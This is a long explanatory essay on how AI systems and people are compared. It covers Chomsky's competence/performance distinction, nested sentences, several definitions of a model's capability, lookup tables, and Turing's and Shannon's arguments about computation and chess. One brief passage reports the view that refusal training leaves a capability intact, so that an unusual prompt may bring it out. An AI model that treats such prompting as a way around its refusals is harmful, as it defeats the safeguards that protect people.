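# Exceeding Human Performance and Exceeding Human Cognitive Capacity: How Programs and People Are Compared

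## The claim and the distinction behind it

Programs now do many things that people do, such as arithmetic, chess, translation and face recognition. Comparisons between the two usually rank the program below, at or above "human level". What such a ranking means depends on which of two everyday senses of "capability" is intended. One is performance, which is what a person, animal or program actually does on a task under given conditions. The other, called capacity here, is what the same system could do, given its internal organisation, if certain incidental obstacles were removed. An accountant who adds up a column wrongly at midnight has performed badly, but we wouldn't conclude that she has lost the capacity to add.

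In *Noam Chomsky Speaks on What ChatGPT Is Really Good For*, an interview dated 3 May 2023, Polychroniou (2023) asked the linguist Noam Chomsky whether machines were likely to become smarter than people, given that AI had already surpassed human capabilities in chess. Chomsky answered that it depends on what "capabilities" means. If it means performance, the answer is "definitely yes", and such programs are old news. He said that a laptop's calculator far exceeds what people can do, "if only because of lack of time and memory". People understood in the 1950s that a program with enough computing power and long preparation would one day defeat a chess grandmaster "who is playing with a bound on memory and time". Chomsky considered the eventual victory (IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997) pretty much publicity for IBM. He then said that the desert ants in his backyard,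 which have minuscule brains, exceed human navigational capacities "in principle, not just performance".

By Chomsky's distinction, an insect surpasses people in a deeper way than a chess program does. He did not spell out his reasoning, but the natural reading is that a person who knows how to multiply lacks only the calculator's speed and storage, and with enough of both would get the same answers, whereas extra time and memory would not give anyone the ant's way of finding its nest. The distinction depends heavily on what people can do "in principle." Experiments would have to establish whether the claim is true of ants, and the interview contains none.

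### Knowing a language and using it

The distinction comes from linguistics. Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, separated competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Ordinary talk is full of false starts, broken rules and changes of plan, so a linguist who treated a recording of it as the language would describe these disruptions along with the grammar. Chomsky therefore studied an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by "grammatically irrelevant conditions" such as limits of memory, distraction, shifts of attention, and slips in applying that knowledge. The linguist uses actual speech to work out the system of rules that the speaker has mastered.

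The book cautions that speakers need not be aware of the rules and may be wrong about them, so competence is not what people report knowing. It adds that a grammar describes the knowledge people use to produce or understand a sentence, not the steps they go through.

In the 2023 interview, Chomsky traced the idea back to Aristotle, who distinguished possessing knowledge from using it. A sleeping English speaker, for example, still knows English. Chomsky also applied the term "competence" well beyond language, saying that insects surpass "human capacities understood as competence". An ant presumably has no knowledge in the sense that a speaker does, which is one reason to prefer the more neutral word "capacity" when comparing species and programs.

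### A sentence that outruns memory

The standard illustration is a grammatical English sentence that hardly anyone can follow at first hearing. It builds on a simple sentence, "the man is my friend". In English, a clause after a noun can show which person the speaker means, as in "the man who the boy pointed out is my friend". The added clause contains another noun, "the boy", which can take a clause of its own. Adding one gives "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out is my friend", an example from Chomsky's book with its ending slightly shortened. Both additions use the same rule, and the rule sets no limit on how many times it can be applied.

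By the time a listener reaches "the students", they have heard three nouns without their verbs. The verbs then arrive in reverse order: "recognized" goes with the students, "pointed out" with the boy, "is" with the man. The listener has to remember all three nouns and match the most recent one first, and each further clause of this kind adds another. Linguists call this centre embedding. "This is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese" could run on for a page and still be easy to follow, because the listener hears what the cat did before the rat is mentioned. Ohio State University's *Memory Limits in Sentence Processing*, a set of lecture notes, makes the same point about one model of how people work out a sentence's structure. In that model, clauses that branch only to the left or only to the right leave one unfinished fragment at a time, and only centre embedding leaves several.

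There is a mathematical side to this. As *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains, centre-embedded sentences remain grammatical at any depth, and no finite-state automaton can capture them. Such an automaton is a device with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. The argument is short:

- Suppose the device has *k* states, and feed it the openings of *k* + 1 sentences, the first with one noun waiting for a verb, the second with two, and so on.
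- There are more openings than states, so at least two of them, with *i* and *j* waiting nouns, leave the device in the same state.
- Now supply *i* verbs. The device must treat both sentences alike, although one is complete and the other has the wrong number of verbs. It gets one of them wrong.

A brain is finite too, so a person must also fail at some depth of nesting. Those who say that people still have the capacity for unlimited nesting are describing a person as a general rule attached to a small memory, and counting only the rule as the capacity.

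Chomsky argued that this description is better than saying that English has a rule against deep nesting. He called a sentence "acceptable" if it is natural and a listener grasps it at once "without paper-and-pencil analysis", and "grammatical" if the rules of the language assign it an interpretation. The sentence about the man and the boy is low in acceptability but high in grammaticality. He argued that capping how often a rule may apply would not exclude such sentences, because different rules, each applied once, can produce something just as unmanageable. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) adds that the difficulty grows with each level of embedding and also depends on things like whether the innermost noun is a pronoun. That looks more like a load on memory than a prohibition, but the gradual increase cannot settle the matter alone, because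 Chomsky held that grammaticality also comes in degrees.

The mention of paper and pencil matters because a reader given paper and a minute can work out the meaning. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, contrasts this kind of failure with that of an English speaker who knows no Mandarin and hears a sentence in it. That listener lacks the relevant knowledge, and paper would not supply it.

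However, the example is less clear-cut than it first appears. Chomsky reported that a clause nested inside another of the same type seems to cause more trouble than other kinds of nesting, and he saw that a finite memory alone does not predict this. He suggested, only as a plausible explanation, that the listener's sentence-analysing mechanism cannot easily start a procedure while it is still running that same procedure. If he was right, part of the difficulty comes from how the mechanism works and would remain even with a larger memory. In the 1965 book, Chomsky classes this as a limit on performance, which is reasonable for a theory of grammar. But someone interested in what people can understand, rather than what their grammar permits, could fairly class it as part of the internal organisation that defines the capacity.

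Some linguists reject the idealisation. Kornai argues that natural languages are finite-state, which would mean that unlimited nesting was never part of what speakers have. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) makes a more general objection, modelled on the philosopher W. V. Quine's attack on the logical positivists. It argues that all evidence of an inner language faculty comes from performance, so the distinction between the faculty and performance is an article of faith. Chomsky accepts the premise, saying in both the book and the interview that performance provides evidence about the internal system. But the conclusion doesn't follow, since scientists routinely infer what they cannot observe from what they can. The objection still means that anyone who credits a system with a capacity it fails to show should be able to name the obstacle and predict what happens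 when it is removed.

Psychologists have done this, and the apparent difference has sometimes disappeared and sometimes remained. Firestone recalls that babies drop their toys as though they did not know that unsupported objects fall. Perhaps they only lack control of their hands, so experimenters showed infants displays in which objects either rested on a surface or floated. The infants stared longer at the floating ones. The failure had come from an auxiliary factor, a cause outside the capacity being tested. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. A research project therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, but even without that obstacle he learned only some words and short phrases, never syntax.

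The same reasoning applies to programs, though people disagree about how far. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) holds that a single success or failure does not settle whether a model has a capacity. Its example is a base model, a language model that has only learned to continue text. Such a model may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required format, yet assign higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. *Large Language Models as Proxies* finds no meaningful counterpart to the human distinction in current language models. It argues that there is no reason to think more time or working memory would change how they handle nested sentences. The first work is concerned with answer format and the second with memory, so both could be right about the models they discuss. The second claim seems less likely to hold for newer systems that write out long working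 before they answer.

### Three claims that need different evidence

When people say that a machine has surpassed humans, they may be making any of these claims:

1. The program scores higher than people on a task.
2. The program has a capacity that people lack.
3. The program explains how people do the task.

It is easy to show that a program exceeds human performance on a test, because we can run the test. A few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person, but nobody thinks they could drive a car. A participant in a debate on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog gives the digit example and adds that if high scores on IQ tests made a superintelligence, we would have had one since the 1970s.

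The second claim is about what would happen under other conditions, and a score alone cannot settle it. People know how to repeat a list of digits but fail when the list gets long. If the capacity is knowing how to repeat a list, a program that repeats longer lists has nothing that people lack, because memory is only an incidental limit. If the capacity is memory span, which that part of an IQ test is meant to measure, the program has far more of it. A score can also overstate a program's capacity, since a program with a stored list of answers may do well until it gets a new question. Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, used this point to distinguish people, who produce and understand an unlimited variety of new sentences, from a device that merely lists the grammatical sentences it hears.

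In his interview, Chomsky illustrates the third claim with a character called Tom Jones, an engineering enthusiast. Biologists study how insects navigate, and Jones tells them that the problem is solved because airline pilots get the same or better results. Anthropologists study how Polynesian sailors use stars, wind and currents to reach a chosen island hundreds of miles away, and Jones tells them that naval vessels do it all the time. Jones is right about the results, but that has no bearing on how the insects or the sailors navigate.

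Chomsky thinks that enthusiasts for language models make Jones's mistake about how children learn to talk. He was replying to the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the linguist Daniel Everett in an email exchange conducted by Mirfakhraie (2023), *ChatGPT and human intelligence*. Everett had said that ChatGPT falsified the claim that innate principles are necessary to learn a language. Chomsky answered that children learn from sparse data while the models scan astronomical amounts, and that the models do equally well with languages no child could acquire. The latter claim is empirical, and experimenters have since tested it. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) takes the opposite side, treating the models' success as a sign that the long research programme on learning language through prediction had merit.

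Both sides are partly right. A single program that acquires a language without inborn grammar, however much text it needs, is a counterexample to the claim that no learner of any kind could do so. Its success is much weaker evidence about how children manage with the little they hear. A program that explained human language use would sometimes have to score badly. A good model of a human listener should have trouble with the nested sentence about the man, the boy and the students, and *Large Language Models as Proxies* criticizes current models for offering no good explanation of why deeper nesting is harder.

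Chomsky sometimes moves from the third claim to the second. He says in the interview that chatbots cannot in principle match human linguistic competence, because their design does not separate possible human languages from impossible ones. That is a reason to doubt them as theories of the human mind, but a much weaker reason to think they cannot do something people can, since being able to learn additional languages is not an incapacity. ZNetwork's *Artificial Intelligence Friend or Foe*, a commentary on these arguments, asks whether reaching similar results by a different path means that a program has not reached them at all. Chomsky could reply that by competence he means the particular system in the human brain, so anything built differently lacks it. That reply is consistent, but it turns the comparison into one between mechanisms, and no score or ability could then change the answer.

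This leaves the second claim as the hard one, and Chomsky does not obviously apply one standard to it in his three examples. With paper, a person can multiply as a calculator does, which seems to show that the person had the capacity all along. With a compass, a clock and a chart, a person can navigate as well as an ant or better, as Tom Jones's pilots do, yet Chomsky says that the ant is superior in principle. Perhaps the difference is that paper only stores what the person's own procedure produces, while a compass supplies information that the person's senses do not. That could justify treating the two cases differently, but someone would have to defend it. Chess raises a further problem, because the program's memory and time are also limited and Chomsky mentions the limit only for the grandmaster. If no limits may be set aside, capacity is no different from performance, and the calculator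 exceeds the person in both. But it is hard to say what a patient person with instructions could not do if every limit may be set aside. Anyone comparing a person with an ant or a program therefore has to explain which limits may be set aside and why.

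## Defining a capability

People who measure what programs can do use at least four definitions of "can", which differ mainly in the limits they hold fixed. To see how they differ, suppose a program and a person each get the same 100 mathematics problems. The program solves 80 with one attempt at each, and 97 with ten attempts at each if a problem counts as solved when any attempt is right. The person solves 60 in an hour and 95 in a week.

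### Success at a stated rate

The simplest definition is that a system can do a task if it succeeds at a stated rate under stated conditions. If the required rate is 75%, the program qualifies with one attempt, while the person needs more than an hour. If it is 90%, the person still needs more than an hour, and the program needs more than one attempt.

The definition doesn't include a rule for how many of the program's attempts equal a given amount of the person's time, so the ranking depends on which scores we pair. With one attempt for the program and an hour for the person, the program leads 80 to 60. If the person has a week instead, the person leads 95 to 80. With ten attempts for the program and a week for the person, the program leads 97 to 95, a gap that chance could easily produce on 100 problems.

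Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, apply the definition to one problem at a time. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it has some probability *p* of solving a given problem on a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In the invented example, if *p* were 0.8 for every problem, all ten attempts would fail on only about one problem in ten million, and the program would have solved all 100. It solved only 97, so the 80% must be an average across problems, with *p* much lower for some than for others.

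Wang and colleagues place a problem beyond a model if *p* is below about 0.023, and within its capability if *p* is at least 0.125. The lower figure comes from a statistical rule of thumb that after 128 failures and no success, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/128. The upper figure corresponds to an average of one success in eight attempts. They call this reliable, though a model would still fail all eight attempts about a third of the time on a problem exactly at that threshold. By the same reasoning, ten failures are weak evidence that a problem is beyond a program. The invented program never solved three of its problems, but its real chance of success per attempt on each could be as high as 26%.

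They use these thresholds to argue that training can create capabilities. If a model gets each of a problem's five independent steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or 0.0024, and 128 attempts will usually produce no correct answer. Training that rewards correct answers might raise the success rate to 70% on each step and to 0.168 on the whole problem, which is above the upper threshold. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success on the chains closely followed the product of the success rates on the steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

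Other researchers hold that such training only draws out what a model could already do. This dispute is partly about what "capability" means. Under Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, a model that already knew every step and now makes fewer mistakes has improved its performance. The earlier judgment that the untrained model was "incapable" also depends on stopping at 128 attempts. With 1,000, the model would have about a 91% chance of solving the problem at least once.

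However, removing the limit on attempts would make the definition useless. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every word at random. Any finite answer has some chance of appearing, so with unlimited attempts UNIFORM would solve every problem that has a written answer, though someone else would have to recognise the answer. A milder form of this problem affects the invented program's 97. Ten attempts help only if something picks out the right one, whereas the person who works for a week hands in one answer per problem.

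Observed success can also understate what a model can do. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a model whose score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by almost half after further training. The model often gave the right answer but then kept writing, because a fault in the training had removed the signal that teaches it to stop. Fixing the fault raised the score from 25.14 to 66.44 without any change to the training data. Li and colleagues therefore define a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. This definition still relies on observed success, but grouping items by the form of answer they require makes such a fault easier to find.

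### Success when the model tries

A violinist who is asleep or unwilling to play still has the ability to play the violin. Philosophers have long tried to explain this by saying that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt the idea to programs. They say a model can do a task if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries" to do the task. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of picking words from the model's probabilities.

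An output counts as an attempt at addition if "the model was adding" explains it better than any rival explanation. Trying in this sense does not require a will or an intention. Harding and Sharadin propose testing whether the output changes when something relevant to the task changes and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. If the user had first told the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would still be correct, but it would stay at 57 when 24 replaced 23, so the model would be repeating a number. An attempt can also fail, as when a model tries to add but answers 58 for 23 + 34 in any wording and 59 for 24 + 34.

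BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether it could tell if one sentence follows from another. Harding and Sharadin cite work by McCoy and colleagues, who traced much of this success to shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on new examples designed so that the shortcuts would fail.

An evaluator who follows this account discards the outputs that are not attempts and counts successes among the rest. On this account, training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries, so the capability remains and an unusual prompt may bring it out. Asking a model to reason step by step instead raises its chance of success when it tries. If very few outputs are attempts, the evaluator has little evidence about whether the model has the capability.

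Harding and Sharadin would also test each system under the conditions that suit it best, since the same conditions may hamper one more than another. In the invented example, that seems to mean giving the program ten attempts and the person a week, and they then score about the same. But if picking the right answer out of the ten counts as outside help, the program's score should be 80 and the person is ahead. The account guards against conditions that give the model the answer, because a model that merely copies is not trying. That doesn't settle this case, since all ten answers may be real attempts, so excluding the outside checker would need a separate reason.

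The hardest case for the account is a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to try to write hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the difficulty and suggest a possible repair, which is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. For a language model, they suggest measuring availability by how probable the action is. This handles the case, but it makes the definition depend on observed frequencies, which it was meant not to rely on.

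### Capacity under ideal conditions

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how well a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They avoid the usual phrase "internal knowledge" because critics might object that only people know things.

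Performance does not always reflect competence. A student can pass an exam by cheating, and a student who knows the material can panic and fail. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models look almost exclusively for cases of the first kind, where a model succeeds without being competent. They think that a model's failures deserve the same suspicion as its successes, since auxiliary factors may cause a competent model to fail.

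Ideal conditions are hard to specify. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, built by Geiping and colleagues, that can repeat an internal processing step as many times as the experimenter chooses. In one test sentence, a person put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the "blank" were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". The early mistake was therefore poor evidence that the model could not solve the problem. But this model has no natural number of repetitions, so anyone who calls a condition ideal has to justify the number they choose.

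By this definition, the invented scores do not yet show which of the two is more capable. They are lower limits on what each could do, and we can conclude little from 97 against 95 until we know why each still fails on the rest. The person's rise from 60 to 95 suggests that the one-hour limit was the main obstacle, and with another week the person might solve the last five problems.

A person given a week can also learn something. If she studied a textbook on Tuesday and then solved 20 problems using a theorem she had never seen before, she probably couldn't have solved them on Monday. She was able to learn the method then, but hadn't yet learned it. A program whose trained network stays fixed, and which keeps no notes between attempts, doesn't learn over ten attempts, because each is another draw from the same probabilities. If the person's learning counts as part of her capacity, we should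 presumably also ask what the program could do after further training.

### A position on a scale of difficulty

Psychologists who design tests often treat ability as a position on a scale, with the difficulty of each problem marked on the same scale. A standard formula, from what they call item-response theory, connects the two:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here P(success) is the probability that a test-taker solves a problem, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and *b* is the problem's difficulty. The notation exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The slope *a* sets how sharply the probability of success falls as problems get harder. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the probability is exactly one half. The probability approaches 1 when ability is far above difficulty and 0 when it is far below.

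Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) use the high jump as an analogy for capability in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. We can predict how an athlete will do at any height if we know that she can clear two metres, but we can predict very little if we know only that she cleared 85% of her attempts, because we don't know how high the bar was.

Researchers often report ability as the difficulty at which success falls to 50%. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses a fitted curve to report an ability of 4.3 for the language model Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct on questions rated from 0 to 5 by how much knowledge of natural science they demand. The evaluation organisation METR uses the same kind of threshold but measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person.

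A stricter threshold lowers the reported position. For 80% success, *a*(θ − *b*) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so the problem has to be 1.39/*a* units easier than the one solved half the time. If every system has the same slope, they all shift equally and the ranking stays the same. If their slopes differ, the ranking can reverse. Suppose one system has an ability of 5 and a shallow slope of 0.5, and another has an ability of 4 and a steep slope of 2. At 50% the first is ahead, by 5 to 4. At 80% the second is ahead, by 3.3 to 2.2. A stricter threshold gives more weight to consistency on easier problems and less to occasional success on hard ones.

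If all 100 problems in the invented example have difficulty 0 and the slope is 1, the program's ability is 1.39 with one attempt and 3.48 with ten, and the person's is 0.41 in an hour and 2.94 in a week. These abilities are in the same order as the raw scores because the formula only rescales them. The program and the person each still have a different ability under each condition, so θ by itself measures performance. But the scale also allows predictions about other problems, such as that on problems of difficulty 2, the program would solve about 35% with one attempt and the person about 72% in a week.

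Using a single scale also means assuming that problems are hard in only one way. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) instead propose a profile of ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, which gives the percentage of a human sample that the program outperforms on each. A program's abilities can be so uneven that an average would describe none of them. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that models tested on parts of a standard adult intelligence scale scored at or above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension and working memory, but below the 1st on perceptual reasoning.

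Combining a profile into one prediction requires deciding whether strengths make up for weaknesses. Prunty and colleagues use a version of the formula with a setting that ranges from averaging the abilities a problem requires to counting only the weakest. They also found that the abilities are hard to separate. Two language models rated 19,535 test items for 18 kinds of mental demand. The researchers dropped two kinds on which the raters disagreed and merged the other 16 into eight, because items that were demanding in one way tended to be demanding in several. Measured this way, the invented program and person might have no overall ranking, because the program could be better at algebra and the person at geometry.

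Whichever definition they choose, evaluators must also decide what counts as part of the program. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose its parts and people use it as a whole. They admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

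### A table of every product

Multiplication is a clear test case for the four definitions. A program could have no procedure for multiplying, only a stored table of every pair of ten-digit numbers and their product. There are nine billion ten-digit numbers, so the table would need about 10^20 entries, enough to fill tens of millions of ten-terabyte disks. The program would fail on two eleven-digit numbers because the table has no entry for them. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) made famous a larger version of the idea, a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a fixed length and replies by looking up the next line.

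On ten-digit problems the table scores 100%, so it can multiply if capability is judged by observed success. It also passes the test for trying, because changing a digit changes the output and rewording the question does not. Harding and Sharadin would probably accept this result within limits. They say that someone who had memorised every Ming vase in existence could fairly claim to be able to tell genuine ones from forgeries. By the same reasoning, the table can multiply ten-digit numbers, though it cannot multiply in general. If difficulty is measured in digits, its success rate falls from 100% at ten digits to zero at 11.

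A pocket calculator with room for only ten digits per number would produce the same results as the table. With more room, the calculator could multiply 11-digit numbers by the same procedure. But any disks added to the table would be blank, so someone else would have to work out the new products and write them in. This suggests that memory is an incidental limit if adding more of it, blank, would let the system succeed on new cases. By that test, a lack of paper is an incidental limit for a person who knows long multiplication. Millière and Rathkopf argue similarly that a model relying on such a table would not be competent at arithmetic, because it could not apply what it had stored to new cases.

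Using stored answers is not a flaw in itself. People multiply large numbers by memorising the products up to nine times nine and using a procedure to combine them. A trained network can also contain both a procedure and stored answers, and the two can conflict. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments by Nanda and colleagues on a network learning a kind of addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock. The network had already formed a general procedure, but memorised answers interfered with it and lowered the network's score on new sums until later training removed them. The researchers found the procedure by examining the inside of the network, because a test score would not have revealed it.

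### Whether the method has to be human

Block drew a stronger conclusion from his machine: whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, so two systems could be alike in everything they do or would do while only one was intelligent. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) replied that the machine's linguistic behaviour disqualifies it, not its inner processes. The multiplication table's failure at 11 digits gives him some support, because that failure shows in its behaviour. Block could answer by enlarging the table until it covered every question anyone would ever ask, and then only inspecting the inside would expose it. Comparisons of real people and programs do not need to settle this dispute. Tests always leave some cases untried, and knowing how a system works helps predict what it will do with them.

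Neither side of that dispute requires a program to work as people do. Block imagines Martians who talk, trade and write journal articles as humans do but whose minds process information quite differently, and says that denying them intelligence for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". Millière and Rathkopf call the same mistake about language models "mechanistic chauvinism". It assumes that a strategy unlike ours must lack generality, even when the model does as well as people or better. A network that has learned a general way to add is competent at addition, even if its method is strange. They also warn against defining competence by the human mechanism, because if competence required neurons, an experiment on a program would be pointless.

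The standard must also apply to people. A person who finds her way home using landmarks and reasoning is still navigating, even though an ant does it differently. If ants exceed people in principle, they must achieve some result that people could not, even with more time and more blank memory.

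## What unlimited time and memory would allow: the mathematical argument

Whether a program could achieve a result that people could not is partly a mathematical question. The mathematician Alan Turing answered most of it before anyone had built an electronic computer, by describing a person doing calculations. In the 1930s a "computer" was someone who did calculations for a living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* notes that many thousands of people did this work in business, government and research.

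### A clerk with squared paper

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, wanted to know which numbers a person could work out by following fixed rules. He reduced the clerk's work to a few assumptions:

1. The clerk writes on squared paper, like a child's arithmetic book. Using both dimensions is only a convenience, so one long strip of squares will do.
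2. There is a finite stock of symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart.
3. The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Nobody can distinguish two long rows of nines that differ by one digit without going through them figure by figure.
4. In one step, the clerk changes at most one square, or shifts attention a limited distance along the strip. Anything more complicated is a series of such steps.
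5. The clerk has a finite number of "states of mind", such as remembering to carry a one.
6. The state of mind and the symbols in view settle what the clerk does next.

A finite table can therefore describe everything the clerk does. Each line gives the action and the next state of mind for one combination of state of mind and symbol. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that follows such a table.

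Suppose the clerk has to add one to a number. She starts at the last digit. If it is from 0 to 8, she replaces it with the next digit up and stops. If it is 9, she writes 0, moves one square to the left and applies the same rules there. If she reaches a blank square, she writes 1 and stops. These rules turn 4799 into 4800 in three steps. They would also work on a number with a million digits, and she would still need to look at only one digit at a time.

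Turing said his definition was justified by the limits of human memory. In one version of the argument, the clerk does a single step at each sitting, leaves a note explaining how to continue, and then forgets the work. She doesn't have to remember anything between steps, so a different person could do each one.

Turing also showed that one machine, the universal machine, can do the work of all the others. A table is a string of symbols, so someone can write it at the start of the strip. The universal machine looks up the relevant line, carries it out, and looks up the next. A clerk can do that too, and in 1948 Turing said that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is "in effect a universal machine" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

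With enough time and paper, a person could compute anything that a program can. A Turing machine with enough tape could do whatever a program does on an ordinary digital computer. The machine only follows a table of instructions, and a person can carry out every one of them. So a person who started with the same input and followed the table without mistakes would get the same output. If the program makes random choices, she would also need dice.

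This argument uses only the easy half of Turing's work. The harder half, the Church-Turing thesis, is that a Turing machine can do whatever a person can do by rote. Turing thought that only appeals to intuition could support it, but logicians generally accept it. It covers only rote work. The physicist David Deutsch concludes much more from universality, that people could understand anything that can be understood, but Turing's argument concerns only results that someone could reach by following rules.

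The argument also doesn't cover every conceivable machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary one that completes each step in half the time of the step before, and so finishes infinitely many steps in a finite time. It would exceed people in principle, because it could determine whether any given Turing machine ever stops, which no clerk could do by a fixed method. Nobody knows whether physics allows such a machine, but calculators, chess programs and language models don't work that way.

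### What the steps would cost

Multiplication is a good example of what Chomsky calls "lack of time and memory." Long multiplication pairs every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so two *n*-digit numbers require *n*² single-digit products, plus some additions. Two 20-digit numbers require 400 products, which take just under seven minutes at one per second. For million-digit numbers, the 10^12 products would take about 32,000 years at the same rate. If the clerk wrote out every row in full, at 3,000 digits a page, she would fill over 300 million pages.

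She would also make mistakes. If she got one product in a thousand wrong, she would get all 400 products right about two-thirds of the time, but she would have no realistic chance of getting all 10^12 right. With more time, she could fix this too, by working out each product 11 times and keeping the most common answer. This would take about 350,000 years, and the chance of even one wrong product in the whole calculation would be about one in 2,000, assuming that her mistakes are independent and that she compares the answers reliably.

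Part of the apparent lack of time comes from not knowing a better method, which would save far more time than working faster. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, notes that advanced methods multiply *n*-digit numbers in roughly *n* log *n* log log *n* steps. For a million digits that is under 10^8 steps, or about three years at one step a second, though the formula leaves out a constant factor that could be large.

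A language model would take a clerk much longer. Llama-3.1-405B contains about 405 billion adjustable numbers, and it does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each of them to produce each word or part of a word. At one operation a second, the clerk would need about 26,000 years per word.

### Perfect chess

Chess has a complete solution in the same sense. The method is easier to see in a simpler game, in which two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile and whoever takes the last match wins. It works backward from the end of the game. A player facing one or two matches can take them all and win. A player facing three must leave one or two, and so loses. A player facing four or five can leave three, and so wins. Continuing this way shows that the player to move loses whenever the number of matches is a multiple of three, provided the opponent plays correctly.

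Working backward like this solves any game that must end, has a finite choice of moves, involves no chance and lets the players see everything. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, observed that chess is such a game, because it is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Every position is therefore a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw. Shannon imagined that two players of unlimited intellect would look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

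He also worked out why nobody could play like that. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities. A typical game of 40 moves by each side gives about 10^120 possible lines of play. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need about 3 × 10^106 years to choose its first move. A machine a trillion times faster would still need about 3 × 10^94 years, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

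Different lines of play often lead to the same position, so it takes less computation to work out each position once and store the result. Shannon estimated that chess has roughly 10^43 positions. At 10^18 positions a second, working through them all would still take about 20 million times the age of the universe. The game with matches has a shortcut, since a player facing a billion matches only has to divide by three. Shannon doubted that anyone would find such a formula for chess, because its rules are so arbitrary and complicated.

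Programs that beat champions therefore don't solve the game. Shannon proposed that a program should look a limited number of moves ahead and then estimate which side is ahead, for example by counting nine points for a queen and five for a rook. A person could do those sums by hand. How the grandmaster and the program compare without limits on time and memory depends on whose limits we lift. If we lift them for both, both play perfectly and neither exceeds the other. If we lift them only for the grandmaster, as Chomsky's remark seems to, the program can never win a game in which a perfect player could force at least a draw.

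### The same verdict for every program

Chomsky's view of calculators and chess programs is correct by this standard, but it would be just as correct for every possible program. If a future program proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for centuries, it would still not exceed people in principle, because a clerk with a copy of the program and a few trillion years could have produced the same proof. If no program could ever exceed people by this standard, the standard gives us no information about the programs we have.

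The standard also gives anyone who can check a proof line by line the same capacity as the greatest mathematician who ever lived. Given unlimited time, she could find a proof of any provable statement by writing out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checking each one.

Even the ant loses much of its advantage. If it finds its way home by path integration, adding up its own movements, a person with a written record of those movements could do the same sums on paper. The ant would still have the senses that supply the record, and it would get the answer in time to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Turing's results do not prove that a machine could simulate a brain, but these sums are ordinary arithmetic. Chomsky's contrast between the chess program and the ant therefore can't rest on what each could compute with unlimited resources.

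We can make the comparison informative again by allowing only blank memory, the test that separated a calculator from a stored table of products. Turing's argument assumes that someone gives the clerk the right instructions. An accountant can multiply without being given any, and blank paper and the rules of chess are enough for her to play perfect chess. But blank paper would not give her the 405 billion numbers inside Llama, which came from training on a huge amount of text. She would need either those numbers or both the text and the training procedure. So the model has something she lacks, though it may be better to call it information than capacity. We would have to let her study the same material to find out which it is.

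### Following rules without understanding them

Even when a person has the table, it seems odd to credit her with the result, because Turing did not require the clerk to understand anything. In a 1945 design for an electronic computer, he said that the machine would solve problems that clerks could solve "working to fixed rules, and without understanding".

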